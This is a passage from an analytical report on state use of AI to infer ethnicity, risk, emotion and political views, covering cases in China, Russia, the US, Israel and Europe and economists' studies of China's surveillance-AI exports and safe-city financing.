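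This is evidence of use, although it rests on the word of an official with a budget to defend. Kapitanov has called the system a statistical tool, according to www1.ru's *Cameras in St. Petersburg Learn to Recognize Up to Six Types* (2025). Counting groups by district tolerates more error than identifying individuals, but Nikonov also said the system helps police find overcrowded flats where migrants register, which means sending officers to particular addresses. About a fifth of Russia's population is not ethnically Russian, so a camera set to detect Central Asian migrants will also flag Russian citizens. Valery Fadeev, who chairs the president's human rights council, pointed out that Russian passports don't list ethnicity.

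Russia's other documented uses are mostly for identifying people. In the Novosibirsk region, for example, NtechLab's system has helped find more than 5,000 criminals and missing people in three years, according to Rostec's *Domestic AI Helped Find more than 5,000 Criminals and Missing People* (2026).

### Risk and loyalty in Xinjiang

Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is probably the world's best-documented risk-scoring system, because outsiders have obtained its police app, internal bulletins and a list of people detained through the platform. They obtained the app first, and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineered a copy from November 2017 for Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

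The platform draws on cameras, phone-logging devices, checkpoints, and records of parcel deliveries and electricity use. Officials add more by hand, often during compulsory home visits. The app prompts them to enter a person's height, blood type, car colour, religious and political status and relatives, and whether the person belongs to any of 36 "person types" of special interest. It also has questions about 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs.

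Many of the system's triggers are ordinary behaviour, such as using a phone registered to someone else, consuming more electricity than "normal", leaving one's registered area without permission or staying abroad "too long". Officials also investigate people whose relatives have a new phone number or foreign contacts. Each flag goes to an officer's phone as an "investigative mission", with a form to fill in.

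It's unclear how much AI is involved. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seems to run on simple rules, such as investigating a driver who isn't the car's registered owner. James Mulvenon, a defence contractor who examined the leaked bulletins for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, called the platform a machine-learning system that substitutes for human judgement. Human Rights Watch had the app's code, so its account of the app is more convincing, but no outsider has seen the central system. With either method, the police are inferring who is a threat or disloyal.

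According to the bulletins, the IJOP produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang in about a week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to internment camps and formally arrested 706, together two-thirds of the list. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials placed another 2,096 under preventive surveillance. Some of the rest had died, and other people were still using their identity cards. The Chinese government called the documents a fabrication, but Mulvenon and other experts judged them authentic.

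A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives the reasons for their detention. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a woman, "Ms. T", whom the system flagged for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Researchers called the number and her sister answered. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, without alleging any violence. About four in five of the people in that group were on the list because of what a relative had done.

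Human Rights Watch also interviewed an official who had worked with the system. He said local arrest quotas led officers to detain people more or less at random, including drunkards and people they considered lazy. Later, officers with more flags than they could handle asked leading questions and typed in whatever answer would close the case. Those answers went back into the database, so some of the information the platform used to assess people was made up.

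Authorities have also used the data for tasks such as vetting applicants for police jobs and picking politically reliable workers for labour transfers. The platform may have spread beyond Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor that built the Xinjiang system, also built one in Yinchuan, capital of a region with many Hui Muslims, for nearly $43 million. It is unclear how the police there use it.

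Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* reports that Landasoft, another Chinese supplier in Xinjiang besides CETC, copied IBM's i2 police software and built a platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists. The evidence includes more than 20,000 leaked company emails, according to Associated Press' *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*. IBM said it had no knowledge of any current abuse. The AP's main article, carried by Fortune (2025), concludes that the authorities graded virtually the whole Uyghur population of Xinjiang.

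### Risk scores in democracies

For much of the same period, Chicago's police ran a risk score called the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. The department dropped it in 2019. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated an early version in *Predictions Put into Practice* and found that people on the list were no more likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting, but more likely to be arrested for one. One explanation is that officers used the list to decide whom to look at. In 2020 the city's inspector general criticised the department for relying on arrests that hadn't led to convictions.

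In the Netherlands, police in Roermond used roadside cameras and an algorithm to score passing cars for the likelihood that the people inside were pickpockets or shoplifters. Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) found that the police designed the project around a type of crime they associated with eastern Europeans, so a Romanian number plate could raise a car's score and the police could profile by origin without ethnicity software.

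Some projects have not been deployed. The campaign group Statewatch revealed in 2025 that Britain's Ministry of Justice was studying whether official records could predict who would commit murder. The ministry said the work was for research only.

The gravest allegation concerns the Israeli army in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine quoted six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and that a manual check of a sample had found it right about 90% of the time. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people, whose homes could then have been hit by air strikes. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking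 intelligence. The evidence is weaker than it is for the IJOP because the officers are anonymous and nobody has published the software or its output.

These tools differ from Xinjiang's in scale, and residents of Chicago and Roermond, unlike Ms. T, had courts, auditors and journalists to turn to. But the Chicago and Aksu records show the same flaw in both systems, which treated past police attention as a sign of future danger.

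### Emotion

China's police are the most likely users of emotion recognition, but the public evidence is limited. Article 19, a free expression group, reported in *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) that more than two dozen Chinese companies were offering the technology, some of them for policing. That same year, a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion-detecting cameras in police stations in Xinjiang and that police had tested them on Uyghurs. He said the software displayed a person's state of mind as a pie chart, with red for negative or anxious feelings. This is one anonymous witness's account of a trial, and it does not prove routine use.

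Europe's best-known attempt was iBorderCtrl, a research project that received about €4.5 million from the European Union. A computer-generated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software analysed their facial movements for signs of lying. When a reporter for The Intercept tried it at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019, the system classified four of her 16 truthful answers as false. The project ended that year, and no EU country is known to have put the lie detector into service.

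In 2024 Wired reported, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that the state-owned British company Network Rail had run a trial in which it sent images from station cameras to Amazon's software, which estimated people's age, sex and emotions. The documents list measuring passenger satisfaction as one possible use. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, but generally not by police or border guards.

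### Speech and text

Germany has inferred people's origin from their voices since 2017. When asylum seekers have no papers, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees can ask them to describe a picture over the phone, and software estimates which dialect they are speaking. The office has put the error rate at about 15% for Arabic. Even a correct result doesn't establish nationality, because people speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan. Caseworkers make the final decision, but a mismatch can count against an applicant who is telling the truth.

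India may go further. In January 2026 Devendra Fadnavis, chief minister of the state of Maharashtra, said his government was developing a tool with the engineering institute IIT Bombay to identify undocumented Bangladeshi migrants from their speech. He said it was right about 60% of the time. The task is harder than Germany's because about 97 million Indians gave Bengali as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, and people speak the same dialects on both sides of the border. The tool was still in development, so this isn't evidence of use.

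For text, some of the newest evidence comes from AI companies monitoring their own users. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users, apparently in China, had asked ChatGPT to help with code and sales material for a tool that tracked posts about protests in the West. According to the sales material, the tool sent reports to Chinese security services. It appeared to run on an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes another user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model" that would have compared travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could see what these users typed but not what they built, so the cases show intent, and the first probably involved a working product.

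The United States has an example at about the same stage. In March 2025, officials told the news site Axios that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with Hamas. Guessing that sympathy from posts is a clear case of political trait inference. But at a federal trial that summer, a Homeland Security official testified that most of the names his team examined had come from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. The announcement is well documented, though it is unclear how much of the work AI did.

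### The cases side by side

| Country | Trait | Stage | Type of source | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Uyghur ethnicity | Used (2019), bought again (2022) | Press investigation, tenders, contract | Hikvision products in the 2022 contract |
| China | Risk and loyalty | Used | Police app, leaked bulletins and detainee list | CETC |
| China | Emotion | Tested | One anonymous engineer | Unknown |
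| China | Protest activity and risk, from posts and travel | Proposed, possibly built | OpenAI's account records | Unknown |
| Russia | Ethnicity | Used | Officials' statements, procurement record | Hitech-Integratsiya |
| United States | Risk of involvement in a shooting | Used until 2019 | Independent evaluation, city audit | Police with academic researchers |
| United States | Political sympathy, from posts | Announced | Unnamed officials | Unknown |
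| Israel | Membership of an armed group | Used, according to officers; the army disputes this | Anonymous officers | Army |
| Netherlands | Risk of theft | Used | Amnesty International investigation | Unknown |
| Germany | Origin, from speech | Used | Agency's own account | Unknown |
| India | Nationality, from speech | In development | Chief minister's statement | IIT Bombay |
| United Kingdom | Emotion | Tested | Internal documents | Amazon |
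| EU project | Lying | Tested, ended 2019 | Reporter's own test | Research consortium |

For 2021, V-Dem classified China as a closed autocracy, Russia and India as electoral autocracies, and the United States, Israel, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom as liberal democracies. The table therefore consists mostly of countries at the two ends of the scale and includes no electoral democracies, the weaker kind of democracy.

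That gap is more likely to reflect where people have looked than what governments do. The democratic cases came out through auditors, information requests, court testimony and officers willing to talk to reporters, all of which are scarcer in many electoral democracies. Several of the Chinese cases came out because companies left manuals on public websites, which the companies have since learned to delete.

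## Who sells to whom

In most documented cases of trait inference with a known supplier, the supplier came from the same country as the agency using the tool. The main exception is Amazon, whose software estimated emotions from British station cameras. Nobody has compiled a dataset of cross-border sales of trait inference, so the evidence on trade covers AI surveillance in general, especially facial recognition. China exports more of this technology than any other country, and sells it disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Researchers disagree about how much the buyers' politics matter, and two teams found that regime type does little to predict which countries get Chinese systems.

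### Counting the deals

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 cross-border deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. The April 2025 version describes the method in detail.

A program first downloaded the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's 2019 index, and language software picked out the seller's country, the buyer's country, the company, the year and whether the deal involved a smart city. At least one research assistant then checked each result. Only 313 of the sources described an AI trade deal.

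The team then searched the websites and news coverage of every company in Feldstein's report. This produced 15,351 more sources and raised the total to 1,377 deals. To catch firms that Feldstein had missed, they repeated the search for the new names on a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies from Capital IQ, a financial database. This raised the total to 1,636 deals.

The team used Google as a test case to check whether the software had missed any deals. They reread all 206 Google sources that the software had rejected and found only two deals. The test can't detect sales that nobody reported.

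The deals on the list vary. In 2015 Huawei supplied a safe city system to Laos. In 2018 the German company Bosch fitted security equipment to the Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge. In 2020 an Israeli company announced that "digital intelligence" was helping Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. That phrase matches the marketing of Cellebrite, best known for software that extracts data from seized phones, so the list probably includes some products unrelated to public surveillance.

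The economists limited their statistical analysis to the 100 largest economies, which left 1,488 deals. Within this group, China made 238 deals with 83 countries, and the United States made 211 deals with 57. The United States therefore averaged more deals per customer country (3.7 against 2.9).

Neither China nor the United States dominates the market. China has 250 deals in the full list and the United States has 215, together 28% of the total. Companies in 34 other countries made the rest. Germany has 124 smart-city deals, second to China's 158.

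### What the average buyer gets from China

The economists sort buyers by Polity score. They count countries scoring 7 or more as mature democracies and group the rest as "autocracies and weak democracies". Nearly all countries in the second group score below 6, the usual threshold for democracy, so the results can't show whether weak democracies buy differently from autocracies.

| Average number of deals per country | Mature democracies (48) | Autocracies and weak democracies (52) |
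|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From everyone else | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| China's share | 9% | 26% |
| United States' share | 13% | 9% |

China accounts for about 9% of the average mature democracy's deals (1.6 of 18.2) and 26% of the average weaker regime's (2.2 of 8.5). Weaker regimes sign more deals with China, but the main reason for the gap is that they sign far fewer with anyone else. If the average weaker regime had signed only 1.6 deals with China, as the average mature democracy did, China's share would still have been about 20%.

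Countries vary widely around these averages. Among the weaker regimes, the standard deviation of the total is 8.5, as large as the average. The averages also don't match the totals in the paper's text. At the overall average of 1.9 Chinese deals each, a hundred countries would have 190 deals, not 238, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### The comparison with other technologies

China exports a lot of almost everything, so a large number of surveillance deals doesn't prove that it has a special strength in surveillance. To test whether it does, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other "frontier technologies". They matched ten such technologies from an OECD list, including robotics, drones and genomics, to 16 product codes in UN trade statistics. The match is loose, since one code covers steam turbines.

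The UN has no code for AI, so the AI figures come from the collected deals and the others from official trade records. The economists reduced this mismatch by asking only whether one country sold a product to another at all, not how much it sold. Their equation, in simplified form, is:

link = a + b₁ × (seller is China) + b₂ × (product is surveillance AI) + b₃ × (both) + controls

Each of the 402,300 rows of data is one combination of seller, buyer and product. "Link" is 1 if the sale happened and 0 if it didn't. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The coefficient b₁ measures whether China sells ordinary frontier technology more widely than other countries do, and b₂ measures whether other countries sell surveillance AI less widely than they sell ordinary frontier technology. The coefficient on the interaction term, b₃, measures how much more or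 less widely China sells surveillance AI than its general strength as an exporter and the general rarity of AI deals would predict.

The estimate for b₁ is close to zero (−0.026), so China sells ordinary frontier technology about as widely as expected for its size and location. The estimate for b₂ is −0.356, which means that an average country is 35.6 percentage points less likely to sell a given buyer surveillance AI than another frontier product. Since b₃ is 0.474, China's gap between AI and other products is 47.4 points higher than other countries', at about 12 points in favour of AI. The paper at one point describes the 47.4 points as the gap between China's AI exports and its other frontier exports, but it is the difference between China's gap and other countries'.

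The standard error, which indicates how far an estimate could be off by chance, is only 0.030. However, the benchmark is easy to beat because most countries in the comparison have never exported surveillance AI. China's advantage over the United States, the second-largest exporter, is smaller at 0.172, but still clearly above zero.

### The tilt towards weaker regimes

Autocracies and weak democracies are 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import a given frontier technology from a given country. For surveillance AI, that gap narrows by 3.3 points, to 0.5. The paper's statement that they are more likely to import surveillance AI therefore refers to the mix of what they buy, since they sign less than half as many deals as mature democracies.

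The economists estimated a similar equation for China's own sales, with an interaction term for surveillance AI sold to autocracies or weak democracies. The coefficient of 0.222 means that those regimes are 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, after subtracting any such difference for China's other frontier exports. The same figure for the United States is −0.015, or about zero. No other exporter's sales tilt as strongly toward those regimes as China's, and surveillance AI is the only frontier technology for which China's exports tilt this way.

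The size of the tilt is uncertain, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to about 42 points. Adding controls for the buyer's legal system and religion does not change the estimate, but it then falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that China differs from the United States is firmer. When the economists put both sellers into one equation, China's tilt was 32 points larger than the American one, with a standard error of about 10.

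Company bans on sales to autocracies didn't create the difference between Chinese and American sales. Of the 23 American firms in the data, three have published limits on whom they sell to. According to the paper's summary, IBM restricts sales by regime type, Microsoft refuses to sell to police departments and Google refuses to sell to governments. The first of these policies dates from 2018, so the economists repeated the analysis with earlier deals only. China's tilt was somewhat smaller, at 0.166, but American sales still leaned clearly towards mature democracies (−0.230).

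Beraja and colleagues found no sign that sales of Chinese surveillance AI follow Chinese aid, as countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy the technology. They found that weaker regimes with little AI investment of their own bought more from China. They couldn't test whether Beijing subsidises exports to friendly autocracies or whether Chinese products suit those governments better.

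They also compared regime type with 167 other characteristics of the buyer, one at a time. An above-median population is associated with a Chinese sales advantage of 0.215, and an above-median national income per head with a disadvantage of 0.242. Being populous or poor thus predicts a Chinese sales advantage about as well as being undemocratic does. Many countries are all three, so it is hard to say which characteristic matters.

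### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy surveillance AI to control their populations, they should buy more of it when people protest. To measure unrest, the economists used GDELT, a database that automatically classifies events from news reports around the world. They counted 18.4 million events under a broad definition that includes "disapproval" and "investigations" as well as protests and violence.

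They then compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in other years, allowing for worldwide trends. When unrest was one standard deviation above normal, a country was 7.3 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China that year. Controlling for the country's trend, trade and GDP raises the figure to 9.7 points. The standard errors are 4.1 and 4.8, so only the second result reaches conventional significance, and only barely. One or two years after the unrest, purchases were not noticeably different from normal.

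This pattern would mean little if purchases had already been rising before the unrest. Purchases two years before the unrest were 2.5 points lower than in the year before it, with a standard error of 2.1, so there is no clear sign of an earlier rise. But that is a single comparison between two years, and it doesn't show the order of events within the year of unrest. A contract for a city's cameras takes months to negotiate, so some governments probably started talks before the protests. An approaching election could also prompt both protests and purchases.

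Purchases of other Chinese frontier technology didn't rise with unrest, and neither did mature democracies' purchases of Chinese surveillance AI. Arms imports from China rose with unrest, but Chinese construction investment didn't. This supports the idea that the governments wanted tools of control and weren't just doing more business with China.

The paper also concludes that the effect is particular to Chinese surveillance AI, because it finds no such rise in purchases from the United States. This claim is weaker, because the American estimates are larger than the Chinese ones, at 11 to 24 points, with standard errors of around 14 or 15 points. American sales may respond to unrest too, but the data include too few of them to tell.

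### Why Chinese firms lead

Economists have long argued that countries tend to export what their own people buy in quantity, because a large domestic market lets companies improve a product and spread its costs. They call this the home-market effect. In China, the police are the largest customer for surveillance AI.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between these companies and police or other security agencies. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

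"AI-tocracy" found that local authorities bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Something else, such as a local economic boom, could have caused both, so the study also used the weather to predict unrest, since weather affects whether people go out to protest but probably not what the police buy. The results were similar.

A firm that won its first police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts led to more new software than contracts from other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, in places with similar unrest.

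Part of the benefit of police contracts may come from data. Facial recognition needs many images of the same people from different angles, which street cameras supply. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compared firms whose police contracts came from areas with many high-resolution cameras with those whose contracts came from areas with few. The firms from areas with many cameras released about two more commercial products over three years. Because both groups had won police contracts, the prestige of working for the police can't easily explain the difference.

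Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, dispute this account. The two legal scholars, based in Hong Kong and Singapore, draw on regulations, procurement contracts, company documents, and case studies of firms including Huawei and the facial recognition company Yitu. They argue that the law and the contracts tightly restrict companies' use of government data, and that companies often train on synthetic, public or privately collected data instead.

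They study rules and don't try to measure results, so their evidence can't show that companies follow the restrictions. The economists had also partly anticipated the objection. A company may have to leave the police footage behind but keep an algorithm trained on it, which would help its commercial products just as much. But the economists never saw what data any company received, and inferred it from the number of cameras in the area. The extra products might instead come from engineers learning to handle large camera networks. The economists tried to account for this by looking at each firm's earlier software for storing and transmitting data, and their estimate barely changed, but earlier software is an indirect measure of experience.

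The evidence that police contracts help Chinese companies is fairly strong, whatever the role of data. The evidence that these contracts increase exports is weaker, and state subsidies and low prices must also contribute to exports. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, report that Huawei's telecoms equipment costs up to 30% less than its competitors', partly because of Chinese government support.

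If the home-market argument is right that Chinese companies develop their products for Chinese police, and police standards specify an ethnicity field, then the software these companies sell abroad may contain that field too. None of these studies covered which functions the exported products included.

### The main vendors

Chinese companies supply different parts of the same surveillance systems. Huawei sells the central platform for safe cities, and its 2018 annual report claimed more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) points out that Huawei has a commercial reason to exaggerate, while Western reports from around the same time counted between 18 and 52 countries with Chinese surveillance technology. Greitens thinks the true figure lies in between. ZTE sells similar packages and had reached 160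 cities in 45 countries by 2019, according to Carter and Carter. Hikvision made nearly a quarter of the world's surveillance cameras that year, and Dahua supplies cameras for safe cities. Companies such as Yitu and Megvii provide recognition software that often runs inside Huawei's systems, so their names may not appear in the main contract. CEIEC, a state-owned defence electronics company, has built policing projects in several Latin American countries.

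Some cities combine Chinese and Western technology, and some countries buy from both sides. In the Philippines, Huawei began a safe city project in a business district of Metro Manila, while IBM has smart city projects in Makati, Cebu and Davao. Feldstein's 2019 index lists AI surveillance technology from American companies in 32 countries and from Chinese companies in 63. IBM was the leading American supplier, with technology in 11 countries. Palantir, whose software combines police records rather than recognising faces, was in nine, and Cisco was in six. American companies also advertise sales to autocracies, and Beraja and colleagues reproduce a press release about a deal with Kuwait.

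Japan's NEC was the largest non-Chinese supplier in Feldstein's index, with customers in 14 countries. Its customers include police forces in London, South Wales and the Indian city of Surat, which have all used its face recognition to look for people on watchlists. Watchlist matching identifies people, and there is no good evidence that these forces bought trait inference from NEC.

European companies have competed with Chinese firms abroad and have also sold to China's police. In 2020 Amnesty International reported that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had won a 2015 contract to supply facial recognition to Shanghai's police. It also found that Noldus, a Dutch company, had sold emotion recognition software called FaceReader to China's Ministry of Public Security and to universities with links to the police. Noldus said the product was a research tool and unsuited to mass surveillance.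 The sale to the ministry is one of the few documented exports of trait inference to a police body, and it went from a mature democracy to an autocracy. It doesn't show how the ministry used the software.

Cellebrite is the best-known Israeli exporter of police technology. Its customers have included forces in democracies and autocracies, and in 2021 it said it would stop selling to Russia and Belarus. Another Israeli company, Faception, is closer to trait inference. In 2016 it told The Washington Post that it could identify terrorists and paedophiles from their faces and had signed a contract with a homeland security agency, which it didn't name. The contract would be an example of a government buying trait inference, but the only evidence for it is the company's own sales pitch. Nothing in the research on faces suggests that such a product could work.

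Russia exports less. NtechLab, the company behind much of Moscow's face recognition, announced in 2021 that its software was running at 30 railway stations in western India. Other Russian companies sell network-monitoring equipment, which inspects traffic inside telecom networks and can log, classify or block it by user. The New York Times reported in 2023 that these companies were looking for customers in Central Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. No Russian sale of ethnicity recognition to a foreign government is publicly known.

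### Huawei's projects and regime type

Carter and Carter, political scientists at the University of Southern California, studied Huawei in more depth, using data from AidData, a research project that tracks Chinese development finance. AidData lists 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion in total.

Communications projects, which generally provide telecoms and surveillance equipment rather than surveillance software, account for 90% of this money. The largest recipient, Indonesia, received $391 million, most of it as a single $300 million credit to its state telecoms company, PT Telkom. Costa Rica, one of Latin America's strongest democracies, ranks fourth. The median transfer was only $1.2 million, just above the value of equipment promised to Uganda's capital, Kampala, in 2014 for tracking "illegal activity".

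By value, about 55% of the transfers went to democracies. Without Indonesia, nearly 70% went to autocracies, which looks like the same tilt that the economists found. To test whether this tilt holds up once other differences between countries are taken into account, Carter and Carter used a regression to predict how much each country received each year. The regression included population, GDP per head, Chinese aid, natural resources, coup attempts and democracy, measured with V-Dem's polyarchy index, among other factors. Larger countries, poorer countries and those with more Chinese aid received more. Democracy, coup attempts and natural resources made no difference. Autocracies appear to receive more only when the other factors are left out.

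Greitens, using a third dataset, also found little connection between democracy and adoption. She counted Chinese policing platforms, which combine data from cameras and government records in a command centre, and excluded cities that had only bought Hikvision cameras. She found the platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019, including France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia. Countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt them.

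| | Beraja and colleagues | Carter and Carter | Greitens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they count | Surveillance AI deals from any country | Huawei projects in a database of Chinese development finance | Chinese policing platforms |
| Period | 2008–2021 | 2000–2017 | 2008–2019 |
| Buyers | 136 countries | 64 countries | At least 80 countries |
| Does regime type matter? | Yes, for China's sales | No | Very little |
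| What else predicts sales | Unrest, large population, low income | Large population, low income, Chinese aid | Crime, strategic importance to China |

### How both findings can hold

The simplest explanation is that the products differ. Every government wants a cheap mobile network, whatever its politics, and most of the spending in the Huawei data was on communications. Facial recognition has fewer uses that voters would welcome, so a ruler's wish for control may matter more in the decision to buy it. Carter and Carter draw this contrast and note that sales of Chinese facial recognition go disproportionately to undemocratic countries with a history of unrest.

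This can't be the whole answer, because Greitens's platforms are much like the smart-city systems in the economists' data. But she recorded only whether a country had any Chinese platform, while the economists' 22-point figure compares China's surveillance sales with its sales of other technologies. France and Uganda can both be in her count while China still sells surveillance to a larger proportion of weaker regimes than its other exports would predict.

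The two sides disagree more directly about income. When Carter and Carter control for population and income per head together, the link with regime type disappears. Beraja and colleagues control for the total size of the economy, which doesn't distinguish a small rich country from a large poor one. They tested population and income per head only one at a time, and each did about as well as regime type. Some of China's apparent preference for autocracies could therefore be a preference for large countries where price matters. Adding both variables to Beraja and colleagues' equation would show how much of the 0.222 remains, but their paper doesn't report that test.

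Differences in income are less of a problem for the finding about unrest, because that analysis compares each country with itself from one year to the next, and a country's income and regime type change slowly. This finding is therefore the better evidence that politics affects purchases, though the estimate is imprecise.

The disagreement over aid comes from differences in the data. AidData lists projects that involve Chinese state finance, and countries with close financial ties to China are more likely to have such projects, so a link between aid and Huawei transfers is almost guaranteed. The economists' list includes ordinary commercial sales, where aid is less likely to matter.

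Size and price probably explain much of China's reach, and political control probably also plays some part in facial recognition. How large a part is unclear, and the estimates of 0.222 and zero each come from products and samples that favour that result.

### Limits of the data on sales

Beraja and colleagues depend on what companies and journalists publish. American firms may keep quiet about sales to autocracies for fear of bad publicity, which would exaggerate the contrast with China. To test this, Beraja and colleagues repeated the comparison between China and the rest of the world without the United States, and China's advantage was slightly larger, at 0.494. But this test doesn't correct for any unreported sales by Israeli or European companies, which have similar reasons to be discreet. Chinese contracts can be secret too. Carter and Carter cite Huawei's safe city in Mauritius, where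 the agreement required the police to invoke confidentiality when campaigners asked about it.

The paper runs two checks meant to show that the tilt doesn't depend on the choice of deals. One uses only deals from before the American bans, and the other uses only deals from Feldstein's sources. The two samples should differ, yet the paper reports the same coefficients for China in both, to the third decimal place. This could be a coincidence of overlapping samples, but a copying error seems more likely. The main estimate of 0.222 doesn't rely on either check.

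Feldstein counted government systems, but the economists also included sales between companies, arguing that many private buyers are subcontractors for the state. A shopping centre's purchase of cameras for its own security could therefore count as an import by its country. To address this, they look at smart-city deals alone, where they say governments are the explicit purchasers, and find that China's tilt is about the same (0.243). But smart-city deals make up more than three-quarters of all deals in the summary table, so the check mostly repeats the original analysis.

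Each deal also counts equally, whether it covers one building or a whole capital. The economists know the contract value for only about 5% of deals. Among these, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese sales and $21.5 million for others, which suggests that Chinese deals aren't unusually large. But companies may be more willing to publish some contract values than others.

The data end in 2021, and even an up-to-date count of vendors' deals would miss agencies that download open-weight models. This omission matters more for inferring political views from text than for recognising faces.

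None of the three datasets records what the software infers, which is their biggest gap for studying trait inference. A camera system that labels faces by ethnicity and one that only matches them against a watchlist look the same in a list of deals. The known exports of trait inference are too few to make up for this, and they don't follow the pattern of the facial recognition trade. Noldus sold from the Netherlands to China, and Amazon's software went from the United States to a British railway company. Chinese companies may well have shipped ethnicity-labeling functions to many more countries inside ordinary camera packages, but confirming this would require the manuals and settings of the exported systems.

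## How the systems cross borders

AI surveillance reaches foreign governments by at least five routes: safe-city contracts, ordinary camera sales, equipment inside telecom networks, police training and technical standards, and language models. Nearly all the evidence on these routes concerns AI surveillance in general, but trait inference can enter through any of them, sometimes years after the original sale.

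### Safe-city contracts

Many Chinese safe-city deals start with a loan. In Africa, the deals are typically financed by soft loans, which have easier terms than commercial loans, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Such loans usually require the borrower to hire Chinese contractors, whom the bank often pays directly. The contractors' engineers install the cameras, network and command centre, and the local police run them. Taxpayers repay the loan over many years, so a government can open a command centre long before most of the repayments are due.

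A March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, the source of Semafor's figures, put spending on face recognition and car tracking in 11 African countries at more than $2 billion. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, and Chinese banks are increasingly paying for the systems, the South China Morning Post reports. Both technologies identify people or vehicles, so the $2 billion doesn't measure spending on trait inference.

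Some of that money may not have bought much AI either. The study puts spending by Nigeria, the biggest spender, at more than $470 million. In 2010 Nigeria agreed to pay the Chinese company ZTE $470 million for a police communications and camera network, and legislators later investigated why so many of the cameras didn't work. If the study's figure includes the ZTE contract, it overstates what Nigeria has spent on AI.

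Uganda and Mauritius are among the 11 countries. Reuters reported in 2019 that Uganda's police had bought a $126 million camera system from Huawei. The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei engineers working alongside the police in Kampala had helped intelligence officers access the WhatsApp messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine. Huawei denied this, and the newspaper found no evidence that the company's executives in China knew. The alleged help was hacking and did not involve AI, but engineers who work inside a police headquarters could also switch on analysis functions that no contract mentions.

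Police in Mauritius lease their network of about 4,000 cameras from Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company that built it with Huawei, reportedly with a loan from the Export-Import Bank of China. Involving a company makes the contract harder for the public to see, on top of the confidentiality clause that the police cited to campaigners. Such clauses are common in Chinese lending. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and foreign governments and found confidentiality terms in all those from 2014 onwards. The sample covers loans of every kind, and surveillance is a small part of it.

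Footage normally stays in the local command centre, although buyers can't always be sure that it does. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China denied the report.

Safe-city platforms can run other companies' recognition software, so the police can add trait inference by buying a licence, without replacing their cameras. St Petersburg added ethnicity recognition this way for about $54 a camera. No one has documented a safe-city buyer outside China adding an ethnicity function to a Chinese platform.

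Later purchases can also add new suppliers to a system that began with one contract. Venezuela announced a $1.2 billion deal with the Chinese state company CEIEC in 2013, according to *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Since then, opposition mayors around Caracas have bought their own Hikvision systems, the state of Trujillo has bought Dahua cameras, and the mayor of Los Teques has filmed himself showing off Hikvision recorders that recognise faces and number plates and count people. The study's summary describes face recognition as a working part of the system, but a later section calls the extent of its use uncertain. The study firmly documents that local governments have the function, and it doesn't report ethnicity or emotion recognition.

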